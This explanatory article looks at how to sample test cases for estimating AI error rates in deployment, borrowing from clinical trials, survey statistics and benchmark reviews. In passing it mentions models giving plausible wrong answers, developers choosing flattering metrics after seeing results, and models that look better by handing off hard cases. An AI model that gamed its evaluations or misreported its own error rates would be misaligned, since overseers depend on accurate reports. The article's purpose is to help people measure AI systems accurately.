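# Sampling Design for Estimating AI Error Rates in Deployment

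## How clinical trials sample, and what AI testing could borrow

The error rate of an AI system is the share of cases in which its output is wrong by some stated standard. Developers and outside evaluators usually estimate it before release by running the system on a limited set of prompts and counting the failures. Sampling design is the choice of which cases to run, how many to run, and how to infer the error rate in real use from the results. Statisticians first developed most of the theory to study crops, households and patients, and several people in AI now recommend copying clinical trials.

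Suppose a developer runs a model on 1,000 prompts and it fails on 12 of them. That 1.2% failure rate may differ from the rate users will experience.

### What the 1.2% assumes

The question is about the *deployment distribution*, which is the mix of inputs and contexts the system meets in real use over a stated period, with the frequency of each. The *target population* is the full set of cases the estimate should describe, here perhaps every prompt that users will send in the first three months. Nobody can list those prompts in advance, so the developer draws test cases from a *sampling frame*, a list or stream of available cases, such as 40,000 prompts that staff wrote or saved from an earlier product. The 1,000 prompts drawn from that file are the *sample*. An *estimator* is the rule that turns a sample into a number, here the number of failures divided by the number of prompts in the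 sample.

If the developer repeated the test many times, with a fresh draw of 1,000 each time, the number of failures would vary, perhaps from 9 to 15 to 11. *Variance* measures this spread as the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean, and the *standard error* is its square root. For a simple random draw and a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for this test is √(0.012 × 0.988/1,000), or 0.34 percentage points. *Bias* is the gap between the average of the repeated estimates and the true rate in the target population.

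Suppose that 960 of the prompts were short questions, with 8 failures, that 40 asked the model to work through a long document, with 4 failures, and that long documents make up 30% of real use. If each kind of prompt keeps failing at the rate seen in the test, users will meet a failure rate of 0.7 × 0.83% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 3.6%, three times the test figure. Forty prompts are too few to estimate the 10% precisely, but the test would still understate the failure rate even if the true figure for long documents were well below 10%. Running 10,000 prompts in the same mix would cut the standard error to 0.11 points but leave the gap of 2.4 points unchanged. Mean squared error, the usual measure of total error, is variance plus bias squared, and here bias already accounts for about 98% of it at 1,000 prompts.

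In a *probability sample*, every unit of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the tester can correct for unequal chances by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance. A *convenience sample* consists of cases that someone chose because they were easy to get or interesting. Their selection chances are unknown, so the tester can't calculate these weights. A file of prompts that staff happened to write is a convenience sample, and 1,000 prompts drawn from it at random are still a convenience sample, because the draw is random only with respect to the file.

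### Three principles from drug trials

A standard clinical trial randomly assigns patients to two groups, one that gets a new treatment and one that gets a placebo or an existing treatment. The main statistical guideline for trials is *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, which regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on through a joint body, the ICH. The US drug regulator, the FDA, published it in 1998. Three of its principles are the obvious candidates for AI testing to borrow.

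AI testers could borrow the practice of fixing the sample size in advance. Under E9, the company running a trial writes down beforehand the main outcome, the difference it wants to detect, and the variances or event rates it has assumed. It also states the chance it will accept of a false positive (by convention 5% or less) and of a missed effect (10% to 20%). For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of cases per group is (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 to a 20% chance of missing the effect. If an old model fails on 2.4% of prompts and a new one on 1.2%, the test needs roughly 1,900 prompts for each model. With separate sets of 1,000 prompts, a tester would quite often fail to show that the failure rate had halved. Fixing the number also keeps testers from adding prompts until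 the failure rate looks good, which would bias the reported rate downward.

Trial designers also measure and plan for variability among patients and clinics. The guideline recommends checking partway through, without looking at which treatment is doing better, whether variances and event rates match the assumptions, and recalculating the sample size if they do not. In trials with many centres, analysts should check whether the treatment's effect differs between them. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* (Msaouel, Lee and Thall, 2023) adds a distinction that AI reports often need. Variability describes how much individual cases differ, while uncertainty describes how precisely the data estimate an average. In one kidney cancer trial the paper cites, patients on the new drug had a median age of 60 and ranged from 27 to 81. Enrolling more patients would have reduced the standard error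 of the average age without making the patients any more alike.

Another principle is that trial participants should resemble the patients who will eventually use the drug. Early trials may enrol a narrow group in whom the drug is most likely to show an effect, but the FDA guideline says that by the confirmatory stage participants "should more closely mirror the target population". It recommends relaxing entry criteria as far as possible while keeping patients similar enough to one another for a precise estimate of the treatment's effect. These two aims conflict, and the guideline acknowledges that no single trial can be totally representative of future users, given the influence of place, time and local medical practice. The guideline is also not binding. Resemblance is the most important of the three principles for estimating an AI error rate, but it is also the one that trials follow least.

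### Random allocation is not random sampling

Randomised trials can work without a random sample of patients because they estimate a difference between groups. They enrol whoever volunteers and assign the treatment at random. Frail volunteers, fit volunteers and volunteers with unusually good doctors all have the same chance of landing in either group, so the groups differ only by treatment and chance, and the standard error measures the chance variation. This holds however the volunteers were recruited.

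Msaouel and colleagues point out that patients join a trial as they turn up at participating clinics, so every trial is in practice a convenience sample, and random sampling of patients is virtually impossible. Random allocation supports the comparison between treatments, but estimating how often an outcome occurs in a patient population requires random sampling. The statistician Senn (2022) states the same position in the title of a slide deck, *Clinical trials are about comparability, not generalisability*.

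A drug's relative effect can carry over from trial to clinic even when the death rate does not. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate among volunteers from 4% to 2%, and that ordinary patients, who are sicker, die at a rate of 10% without it. If the drug halves their risk too, 5% of those who take it will die, far more than the 2% seen in the trial. Randomisation does not guarantee that the halving will carry over. That is a separate assumption, which statisticians call transportability.

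Some epidemiologists think researchers should avoid representative samples. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* recounts an argument by Rothman and colleagues that several deliberately unrepresentative groups, such as separate age bands, can reveal effects that one pooled sample would hide. This seems right for causal effects. But a frequency, such as an error rate, depends on the mix of cases, so estimating it from unrepresentative groups requires knowing the real mix and reweighting the groups to match.

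Medical researchers often blur this distinction. Sherry, Passy and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment group-specific inferences in Phase III Randomized Oncology Trials*, reviewed 774 phase III cancer trials with 568,080 patients. In 446 of them (58%), the published paper attached a confidence interval or standard error to the outcome of a single treatment group, as if the patients were a random sample from some population. The practice became more common over time, although reporting guidelines for trials discourage it. In one of their examples, a trial of the lung cancer drug pembrolizumab, the 95% confidence interval for median survival began at 18.3 months, but the median in a more representative set of Dutch patients was 15.8 months. A developer who publishes an error rate of "1.2%, plus or minus 0.7" from a convenience set of prompts is making the same kind of claim as those 446 papers.

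### How far the enrolled can differ from the rest

*External validity of randomised controlled trials* (Rothwell, 2005) examines how large such gaps can get. A trial has external validity if its result can reasonably be applied to a definable group of patients in routine practice. Many of the paper's examples come from surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck, which is done to prevent strokes. One trial of that operation, ACAS, initially rejected 40% of the surgeons who applied and later barred some whose patients did badly. One of its 724 surgical patients died from the operation, or 0.14%. Across 46 published series from other surgeons, 127 of 11,686 patients died, or 1.11%, eight times the rate in ACAS. Surgeons with poor results may be slower to publish them, so the true gap could be wider.

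Selection starts well before anyone applies the entry criteria. Rothwell describes a blood pressure trial in a hospital clinic. Fewer than 10% of people with high blood pressure attend such clinics, only one of the ten doctors there takes part, and that doctor mostly sees young patients whose condition resists treatment. Rothwell combines plausible losses at each stage, from referral through to consent. In the best case 42% of local patients would end up in the trial, and in the worst case fewer than one in 10,000. A prompt also passes through stages before it reaches a test set, since someone has to log it, clear it for privacy, and judge it gradable and worth including.

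Checking that the sample looks like the population only partly fixes this. In a European trial of the same carotid operation, 62 patients assigned to surgery never had it because a surgeon or anaesthetist judged them too frail. Their recorded characteristics, such as age, blood pressure and previous strokes, did not differ from everyone else's. Within five years, 52% of them had had a stroke or died, compared with 27% of the patients assigned to medical treatment. The doctors had seen something that was not in the data. Similarly, a test set that matches real use on topic and length could hide a gap if nobody recorded what makes a prompt hard.

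The same trial also illustrates the opposite problem, that routine data can be perfectly representative and still give the wrong answer about a difference between groups. Comparing patients who had the operation with the 62 who did not suggests that surgery cuts the odds of stroke or death by more than half, but the randomised comparison found no overall benefit. Trials need not recruit narrowly, either. GISSI-1, a heart attack trial, enrolled 90% of the eligible patients who reached hospital within twelve hours, and its death rate without the drug, 13%, was close to that of ordinary practice at the time.

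### Where an error rate belongs

A crossover trial gives every patient both treatments in random order, but the first treatment may still be acting when the second begins. A model that keeps no memory between sessions doesn't have this problem, so a tester can run two models on every prompt and compare them case by case. This gives testers, with little effort, the like-for-like comparison that medical researchers work hard to get through randomisation. The remaining difficulty is getting cases that represent real use, which clinical trials do badly.

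The comparison is still useful for estimating the successor's error rate. If monitoring shows that the current model fails in 5% of real cases, and its successor fails half as often on the test prompts, then 2.5% is a sensible first guess for the successor. That guess could be wrong, because the successor might have improved only on short questions and not on long documents.

An error rate by itself is a frequency in a population, and other branches of statistics have more practice estimating frequencies. Survey researchers select people from a list with known probabilities so that they can use a percentage in the sample to estimate the percentage in the country. In diagnostic accuracy studies, researchers run a medical test on a series of patients and check each result against a reference standard, much as a grader checks a model's output. They have long known that a test's accuracy varies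 with the mix of patients, because advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease.

Drug safety monitoring after approval counts harms in actual use, including side effects too rare for any trial to detect. According to the FDA guideline on trials, confirmatory trials rarely provide conclusive evidence about safety, as opposed to efficacy, because the range of possible adverse effects is so large. Pooling data from everyone who has ever taken the drug gives the best chance of finding the rarer effects, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell which events the drug caused. Analysts must also decide whether to count harms per patient or per year of exposure, much as an AI developer must decide whether to count errors per prompt, conversation or user.

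### Proposals to test AI like a drug

The best-known proposal is about approval. Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern neural networks, called in October 2026 for a licensing process for AI like the FDA's for drugs. Such a process would establish who has to convince whom before release, but not which prompts count as evidence. By Rothwell's account, the FDA did not, as of 2005, require trial patients to be representative of routine practice, so copying drug approval faithfully could still leave the user's question unanswered. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) is also mostly about procedure, in this case the order of testing. It applies the sequence of trial phases to AI tools in hospitals, beginning with a phase in which the tool runs without influencing clinical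 decisions.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the most developed borrowing from clinical trials, sets out five principles and 33 guidelines for studies that randomly give some participants access to an AI system and then measure how the participants do. It covers problems that drug researchers rarely face, such as a control group that quietly uses a chatbot anyway, or a developer that updates the model halfway through the study. It sets the false-positive threshold for new causal claims at 0.5% instead of the customary 5%. Researchers have not yet tested the framework in pilot studies or systematically reviewed it.

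These trials answer a different question from the one about the 12 failures. Suppose a hospital gives half its doctors a model that errs on 5% of their questions. The doctors may catch most of the errors and make fewer mistakes than their colleagues, or they may trust the model too much and make more. The model's error rate is 5% either way, so neither that rate nor the model's effect on the doctors' mistakes can be calculated from the other. The 2026 guidelines expressly exclude tests that only score a model's outputs. Their template for a well-formed claim includes a comparison condition, which "the model fails on 1.2% of prompts" lacks. Some of their advice still applies to such tests, including fixing the model version, naming the population and setting, and treating a single study as evidence about one configuration.

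Schons, a physician who has worked on clinical trials, comes closest to applying trial statistics to a rate. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* objects that AI companies apply safety results well beyond the conditions they tested, and that a typical test for dangerous capabilities relies on one team of three to ten experts. If that team fails to get dangerous help from a model, another equally able team might succeed by chance. Schons would rather run enough independent teams to support a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000 teams with this budget can do it", with 95% confidence. That takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. At a million dollars per attempt, this would cost about $3 billion, compared with perhaps $30 million for a late-stage drug trial.

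Requiring a stated rate and confidence level is clearly better than relying on a few experts' impressions. But the arithmetic holds only if the 3,000 teams are independent random draws from the population of interest, and a company would recruit whoever agreed to take part. The population is also unclear. Schons roughly estimates that 1,000 such groups exist worldwide, a third of the proposed sample. The 3,000 would therefore have to be attempts rather than groups, and a rate per attempt differs from a share of groups because a group that fails once can try again.

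## Defining the error rate and the population it describes

The developer in the opening example counted 12 failures in 1,000 prompts, an error rate of 1.2% per prompt. If the developer had graded whole conversations, or counted refusals as failures, the same model could have had an error rate of 5% or 10%, and each figure would be correct. The error rate has no definite value until the tester chooses an *estimand*, which is the statistical term for the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate.

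Under the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an addendum to the 1998 trial guideline, drug companies define the estimand before they design a trial. They specify the treatments, the patients, the outcome they will record for each patient, how they will summarise it across patients, and how they will handle events that complicate it, such as a patient stopping the drug. The question should determine which data the company collects, although the company may revise a question that no feasible trial could answer. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) notes that the pharmaceutical industry has widely adopted the framework. It was built for treatment effects, but the addendum extends its principles to single-group trials, which are the closest medical equivalent to running one model and counting its failures.

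*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts the framework to AI. Testers first specify the population, how they will obtain and clean the data, what they will measure on each case, and how they will combine the measurements. AI testing often runs in the opposite order. The developer runs an existing benchmark, and the estimand is whatever that benchmark measures. Choosing the estimand after seeing the results also lets a developer pick the most flattering definition.

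### What counts as an error

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations it settles 850 disputes correctly and 30 wrongly, passes 70 to a human agent, and loses 50 customers who give up. If only wrong settlements count as errors, its error rate is 3% of all conversations, or 3.4% of the 880 disputes it settled. If handoffs and abandoned conversations also count, the error rate is 15% of all conversations.

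Trials have the same difficulty with patients who switch drugs or die before the final measurement. The FDA addendum calls these *intercurrent events* and describes several strategies for handling them. A composite strategy treats the event as a bad outcome, which gives the 15% figure for the chatbot. A while-on-treatment strategy uses only what happened before the event, so a conversation the customer abandoned after three sound answers would count as error-free.

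The 3.4% figure is hard to compare across models, as the addendum also warns, because each model settles a different set of disputes. A model that hands over every difficult case will look good. Zhao cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions were correct more often than their predecessors, but also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Whether those models improved depends partly on how the tester scores a declined question.

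The labelling procedure can also change the estimand. Binette and Reiter describe a system that groups patents by inventor. Reviewers started from the system's own groupings and corrected what looked wrong, so they measured only its sufficiently obvious errors. Binette and Reiter think the evaluation should have defined its estimand as those errors instead of mentioning bias as a caveat, since measuring them was still useful for improving the system.

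### Answers, conversations and users

If a model errs in 1% of its answers, the share of 20-answer conversations containing at least one error can be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on how the errors are distributed. It is 1% if every conversation is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 20% if no conversation contains more than one error. If errors are independent, it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, and a user who has five such conversations in a week has a 63% chance of encountering at least one error.

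OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports figures for two units, users and messages. About 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures measure users' states, not model errors, but error rates would also differ between the two units. The company's two figures on suicide are harder to compare because the definition changes along with the unit. The figure for users (0.15%) covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages (0.05%) also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

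Conversations also differ in length. Suppose a month's log holds 900 short conversations of two answers each and 100 long ones of 20 answers each. The model errs in 0.5% of answers in the short conversations and 3% in the long ones, again independently. The expected counts are:

| | Short | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Answers | 1,800 | 2,000 | 3,800 |
| Wrong answers | 9 | 60 | 69 |
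| Conversations with at least one error | 9 | 46 | 55 |

The error rate is 1.8% per answer and 5.5% per conversation. If a tester samples answers uniformly, each conversation has as many chances of being selected as it has answers, so the long conversations, a tenth of the total, supply more than half of the sample. This sample is suitable for estimating the rate per answer. But if the tester checks the whole conversation around each sampled answer, about 24% of the sampled conversations will contain an error, over four times the true rate. The tester can avoid this bias by sampling conversations uniformly instead, or correct it by weighting each sampled conversation by one divided by its number of answers.

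Researchers who randomise whole hospitals or villages to a treatment face a similar choice. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, which extends the FDA addendum to such trials, distinguishes an average that gives every person equal weight from one that gives every cluster equal weight. In the log above, the average of each conversation's share of wrong answers is 0.75%, less than half the rate per answer. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* explains that for a simple difference between treatments, the two averages agree unless the treatment's effect varies with cluster size. For a single error rate, however, the averages can differ whenever long conversations have a higher error rate than short ones.

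*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, uses both kinds of sampling. Its main misbehaviour rates are rates per answer, because the researchers sampled user turns uniformly from ChatGPT logs and graded only the answer to each sampled turn. For a second set of estimates, they picked conversations at random from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and regenerated only the last answer in each. This gives every conversation equal weight and leaves out its earlier answers. The WildChat estimates were less accurate, and part of the gap could come from the different weighting rather than the older data.

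### Whose use, and when

Software engineers define the population with an *operational profile*, a quantitative description of how people will use a program. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a systematic way to determine one, so that developers can divide their effort among the program's functions according to use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models, for which the profile gives the share of each type of task. If pₖ is the share of use in category k and eₖ is the error rate there, the overall error rate is the sum of pₖ × eₖ over all categories.

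A count of known faults is a poor guide to reliability without a profile. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

The same model can have very different error rates for different users. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user who brought nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second would see errors in 13% of cases, and a user with the opposite mix would see them in 41%. The mix can also determine which model has the higher success rate. In an example from Binette and Reiter, Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy formatting questions and 36% of hard ones, while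 Mistral 7B succeeded on 80% and 45%. Llama does better overall if more than about 53% of the questions are easy, and Mistral does better if fewer are.

Testers usually have to estimate the profile from usage logs, and a short log leaves it uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a range of prior assumptions about usage to carry that uncertainty into the final claim. Under a common setting of this method, if 3 of 10 logged tasks involve long documents, the expected share of such tasks is between 25% and 42%. With 300 of 1,000 tasks, the range is only about 0.2 percentage points wide. These ranges don't include chance variation in which tasks ended up in the log.

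Even a long log may omit much of the real use. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business and developer traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They say their rates best represent the remaining traffic. They also found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. An error rate should therefore be reported with the dates it covers and a description of the users.

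### Counting by frequency, exposure or severity

The sum of pₖ × eₖ weights the error rate for each kind of task by how often that kind occurs. For a system that runs continuously, errors per hour may be more useful. An agent that does 100 tasks an hour and fails on 1% of them makes one error an hour. A slower agent that does 20 tasks an hour and fails on 2% makes 0.4 errors an hour, so it is worse per task but better per hour. Someone who needs 1,000 tasks done should prefer the first agent, but someone who has to supervise an agent for a day might prefer the second.

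Weighting errors by severity can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A makes minor errors in 2% of answers and serious errors in 0.1%, while model B makes minor errors in 3% and serious errors in 0.02%. A has the lower error rate, at 2.1% against 3.02%. But if one serious error is as bad as 50 minor ones, A's errors are equivalent to 7 minor errors per 100 answers and B's to only 4. The factor of 50 is a value judgement that sampling cannot settle, so it is safer to publish a separate rate for each level of severity and let readers apply their own weights.

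For the billing chatbot, Zhao proposes a rule that fixes most of these choices. The company would accept a stated version of the service only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is below 2.5%, a threshold used only for illustration. The failure rate is the chance of a failure of severity 3 or higher in one billing conversation with a customer from the stated profile. Such failures might include materially wrong billing advice or disclosure of private account details.

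### The model or the product

People use a product that includes the model, its standing instructions, filters, search tools and often a router that sends some requests to a different model. Suppose the bare model gives a harmful answer in 50 of 10,000 cases, and a filter stops 45 of these but also blocks 1% of the harmless answers. The rate of harmful answers is 0.5% for the bare model and 0.05% for the product. If wrongly blocked answers also count as errors, the product's error rate is about 1%, twice that of the bare model.

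A company that builds its own service on the model needs the first figure, and a user of the finished product needs the others. Routing also affects what an error rate describes. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had begun sending sensitive conversations from other ChatGPT models to safer ones, so an error rate for those conversations describes the combination of models, not any single one. An attack success rate also has a different denominator, because it counts attempts to break the system rather than ordinary requests.

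### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

Developers often report a benchmark score without saying which of two quantities it estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, published by the US standards institute NIST as AI 800-3, February 2026) defines both. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The two estimates are usually close, but their uncertainties differ.

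Benchmark accuracy is defined on a fixed set of questions, so estimates of it vary only because the model's answers vary between runs. If the model always gave the same answers, one run would measure it exactly. For generalized accuracy, the questions are also a sample, and another sample might be easier or harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With 200 such questions and ten runs of each, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 2.2 for generalized accuracy. More runs of the same questions would bring the standard error for benchmark accuracy close to zero, but could not reduce it below 2.0 for generalized accuracy.

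NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, uses GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to illustrate the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST also tried mixed models, which narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions.

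Neither quantity is the error rate in deployment. The wider universe consists of more questions like those in the benchmark, in the same proportions. If a third of a science test is chemistry, a third of its universe is chemistry, whatever users ask about. A model with 90% generalized accuracy on that test might fail 2% or 30% of the time for people who mostly want help with spreadsheets.

OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations reports that its updated model fell short of the desired behaviour in 8% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The company chose these cases because they were likely to cause trouble, and it warns that such error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, likewise acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot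 meet every evaluation objective. The draft calls for defining the objective before selecting benchmarks.

### An imagined population or a real one

A confidence interval for generalized accuracy requires a population from which the questions were drawn, and most benchmarks don't have one. Miller assumes that the questions "were drawn at random from a (hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population". Under this assumption, if someone repeatedly drew new sets of questions from the super-population and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's average score over the whole super-population.

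This supposition lets a tester treat results on 500 questions as evidence about a skill, not just about those questions. But people wrote the questions; nobody drew them at random. The super-population is in effect whatever the questions would be a random sample of, so it is hard to check against real use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that Miller's method does not model the operational profile and implicitly assumes that the test data already represent it.

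*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) instead starts from a *finite population*, an actual list such as every customer-support conversation that a system handled in a given period, or every question in a large benchmark. The list's error rate is a fixed number, which the tester could find by grading every case. The tester grades only a probability sample, and the 95% confidence level refers to repeated samples from the same list. Because all the randomness comes from drawing the sample, the method needs no assumption about how the cases arose.

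Uncertainty also falls as the sample covers more of the list. For a simple random sample of n cases out of N, the usual standard error is multiplied by about √(1 − n/N). Grading 1,000 of 2,000 logged conversations therefore reduces it by 29%, and grading all 2,000 leaves no sampling error. By this reasoning, "1.2%, plus or minus 0.7" is a sound statement about the 40,000 prompts in the developer's file from the opening example, but still not about users.

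The finite-population method fails if conversations are not drawn at random or their chances of selection are unknown. Conversations often reach a human reviewer because a customer complained or a program flagged them. Kawano and colleagues simulated this with PRISM, a dataset in which users had rated every response they received. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others and analysed the result as if it were a random sample. Larger samples did not remove the bias, and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell well below 95%.

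Even a perfect sample of October's conversations describes only October. Kawano and colleagues correctly point out that their interval keeps its meaning when usage shifts, but that meaning is limited to October. A developer who wants a rate for the coming quarter must also assume that the mix of tasks and the error rate on each will stay roughly the same. Williams and colleagues therefore present their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. For estimating a deployment rate, a list of actual conversations still seems a better starting point than an imagined population. Others can check the list and how the sample was drawn from it, and the developer has to defend separately the assumption that future use will resemble past use.

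## Whether test sets contain the tasks users bring

A tester without a log of real conversations has to use cases that somebody wrote or collected, often for another purpose. Exams written for people are an easy source because the questions come with an answer key. Benchmark creators also pay experts to write questions, copy posts from forums where people ask for advice, and generate prompts with language models. All of these methods produce convenience samples.

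### How benchmark creators choose their questions

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded where each benchmark's questions came from. Of the benchmarks, 43% included questions their creators wrote by hand, 43% reused questions from earlier benchmarks, 38% drew on human exams or other existing sources, and 31% included questions generated by a language model. Most benchmarks combined several sources.

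The reviewers found that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling and another 27.0% relied on it in part, about 39% in total. (The paper's recommendations mention only the 27.0%.) Only 17.1% used any random sampling.

These figures understate the problem for anyone who wants a deployment error rate. Bean and colleagues counted convenience sampling only where creators took a readily accessible dataset. More than half of the benchmarks used targeted sampling, in which the creators define a range of tasks and pick questions within it. Even when done carefully, this leaves each task's chance of selection unknown. A random sample doesn't help much if it comes from a collection the creators chose, such as passages of informal text in a database of scientific papers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Nearly all of the 445 benchmarks are probably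 convenience samples of what users ask.

Test questions written for one purpose can be wrong for another. Contestants in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, cannot use calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score on them is therefore weak evidence of how well it does arithmetic with large numbers. Test questions can also differ in format from users' requests. According to *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), multiple-choice tasks made up 32% of the benchmark suite HELM and 71% of the tests OpenAI reported for GPT-4. In a public set of ChatGPT conversations, only about 7% of requests asked the model to evaluate or compare something, which is the closest most users come to asking a multiple-choice question.

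### Health questions, doctor visits and chatbot logs

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple (2026) examined 20,034 queries from six publicly available health benchmarks. The queries included search-engine questions, posts to a medical forum, simulated chats with an AI, and cases built around data from fitness trackers. After removing 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals, they classified the other 18,707 on 16 features, such as the patient's age group, the medical topic and what the person wanted to know.

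OpenAI's GPT-5.2 assigned most of the labels. The researchers had a second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, label 4,967 of the same queries, and the two agreed 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. Two physicians also reviewed a sample of 80 queries and rated 97% of the labels as reasonable.

These checks are reassuring but not conclusive. Two language models can make the same mistake, and the physicians judged labels that a model had already assigned instead of choosing their own. The models agreed least often on what the person wanted (78.5% of the time), and the study's main comparison depends on that feature.

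In that comparison, managing a chronic disease accounted for 5.5% of the benchmark queries but 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. The researchers conclude that the benchmarks barely test some of the most important work in primary care. They acknowledge that doctor visits are only an approximate reference.

A better reference for a chatbot is what people ask chatbots. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, classified more than 500,000 health conversations that people had with Microsoft's Copilot in January 2026. The categories in the three sources only roughly correspond:

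| | Six benchmarks | US office visits | Copilot health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic disease or ongoing care | 5.5% | 39% | 8.0% |
| New symptoms and health concerns | 24.2% | 24% | 10.9% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% | no separate category |
| General health information | 29.3% | not applicable | 40.7% |

The gap in chronic care shrinks from sevenfold to less than 1.5-fold when the benchmarks are compared with Copilot conversations. Part of the remaining gap comes from the two fitness-tracker benchmarks, which contain 3,271 prompts expanded from 857 cases. The Apple researchers labelled all of these prompts as general health advice. Without these prompts, the chronic-care share of the benchmarks would be 6.7%. The true gap could be larger, because some of Copilot's general questions probably came from people with a chronic disease, but the 39% figure is a poor guide to its size.

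People see doctors and use chatbots for different reasons. Someone with high blood pressure may see a doctor several times a year to renew a prescription without having a question to ask. Meanwhile, 11.6% of the Copilot conversations were for study or research and 9.8% were about medical paperwork, neither of which would normally lead to an appointment. Using chatbot logs as the standard instead of doctor visits can also reverse a conclusion. The benchmarks' share of symptom questions matches doctor visits almost exactly, but it is too high compared with chatbot logs.

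Some gaps don't depend on the reference. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 of the 18,707 queries; 62 of those were forum posts, and only nine were in the simulated chats and fitness-tracker cases. Nine cases are too few to estimate with any precision how often a chatbot fails suicidal users in conversation, even if such users are very rare.

Copilot's mix isn't a universal standard either. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same categories to 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Questions about conditions and care made up 12% to 16% of the conversations in each country, but emotional wellbeing accounted for 17.2% in Brazil and 1.8% in Nigeria. The donors were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, so these shares may not hold for all users in those countries, but a developer serving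 Brazil would be unwise to use Nigeria's mix.

### Reporting composition as trials report enrolment

Rajkomar and colleagues propose that benchmark creators publish a profile of their queries. They based the proposal on CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for randomised trials. Researchers who follow CONSORT report who took part, so that readers can judge whether the result applies to their own patients. They don't have to prove that the drug works less well in people they excluded. The query profile would cover medical topics, what users want, how much context they give, how complex and risky the cases are, and whether the queries include data such as lab results. Rajkomar and colleagues have released free software that produces one.

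This part of clinical-trial practice works well for benchmarks too. It takes little work, and without it a reader can't tell whether a benchmark's queries resemble those of their users. But a profile doesn't make a benchmark more representative. It can also leave out traits that its categories don't cover, as the records of the carotid surgery trial left out the frailty that doctors could see. The profile in the table pools six benchmarks, so it depends on how many queries each one contains. A developer who uses only one of the six needs a profile of that benchmark alone.

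### Comparisons with work and with usage

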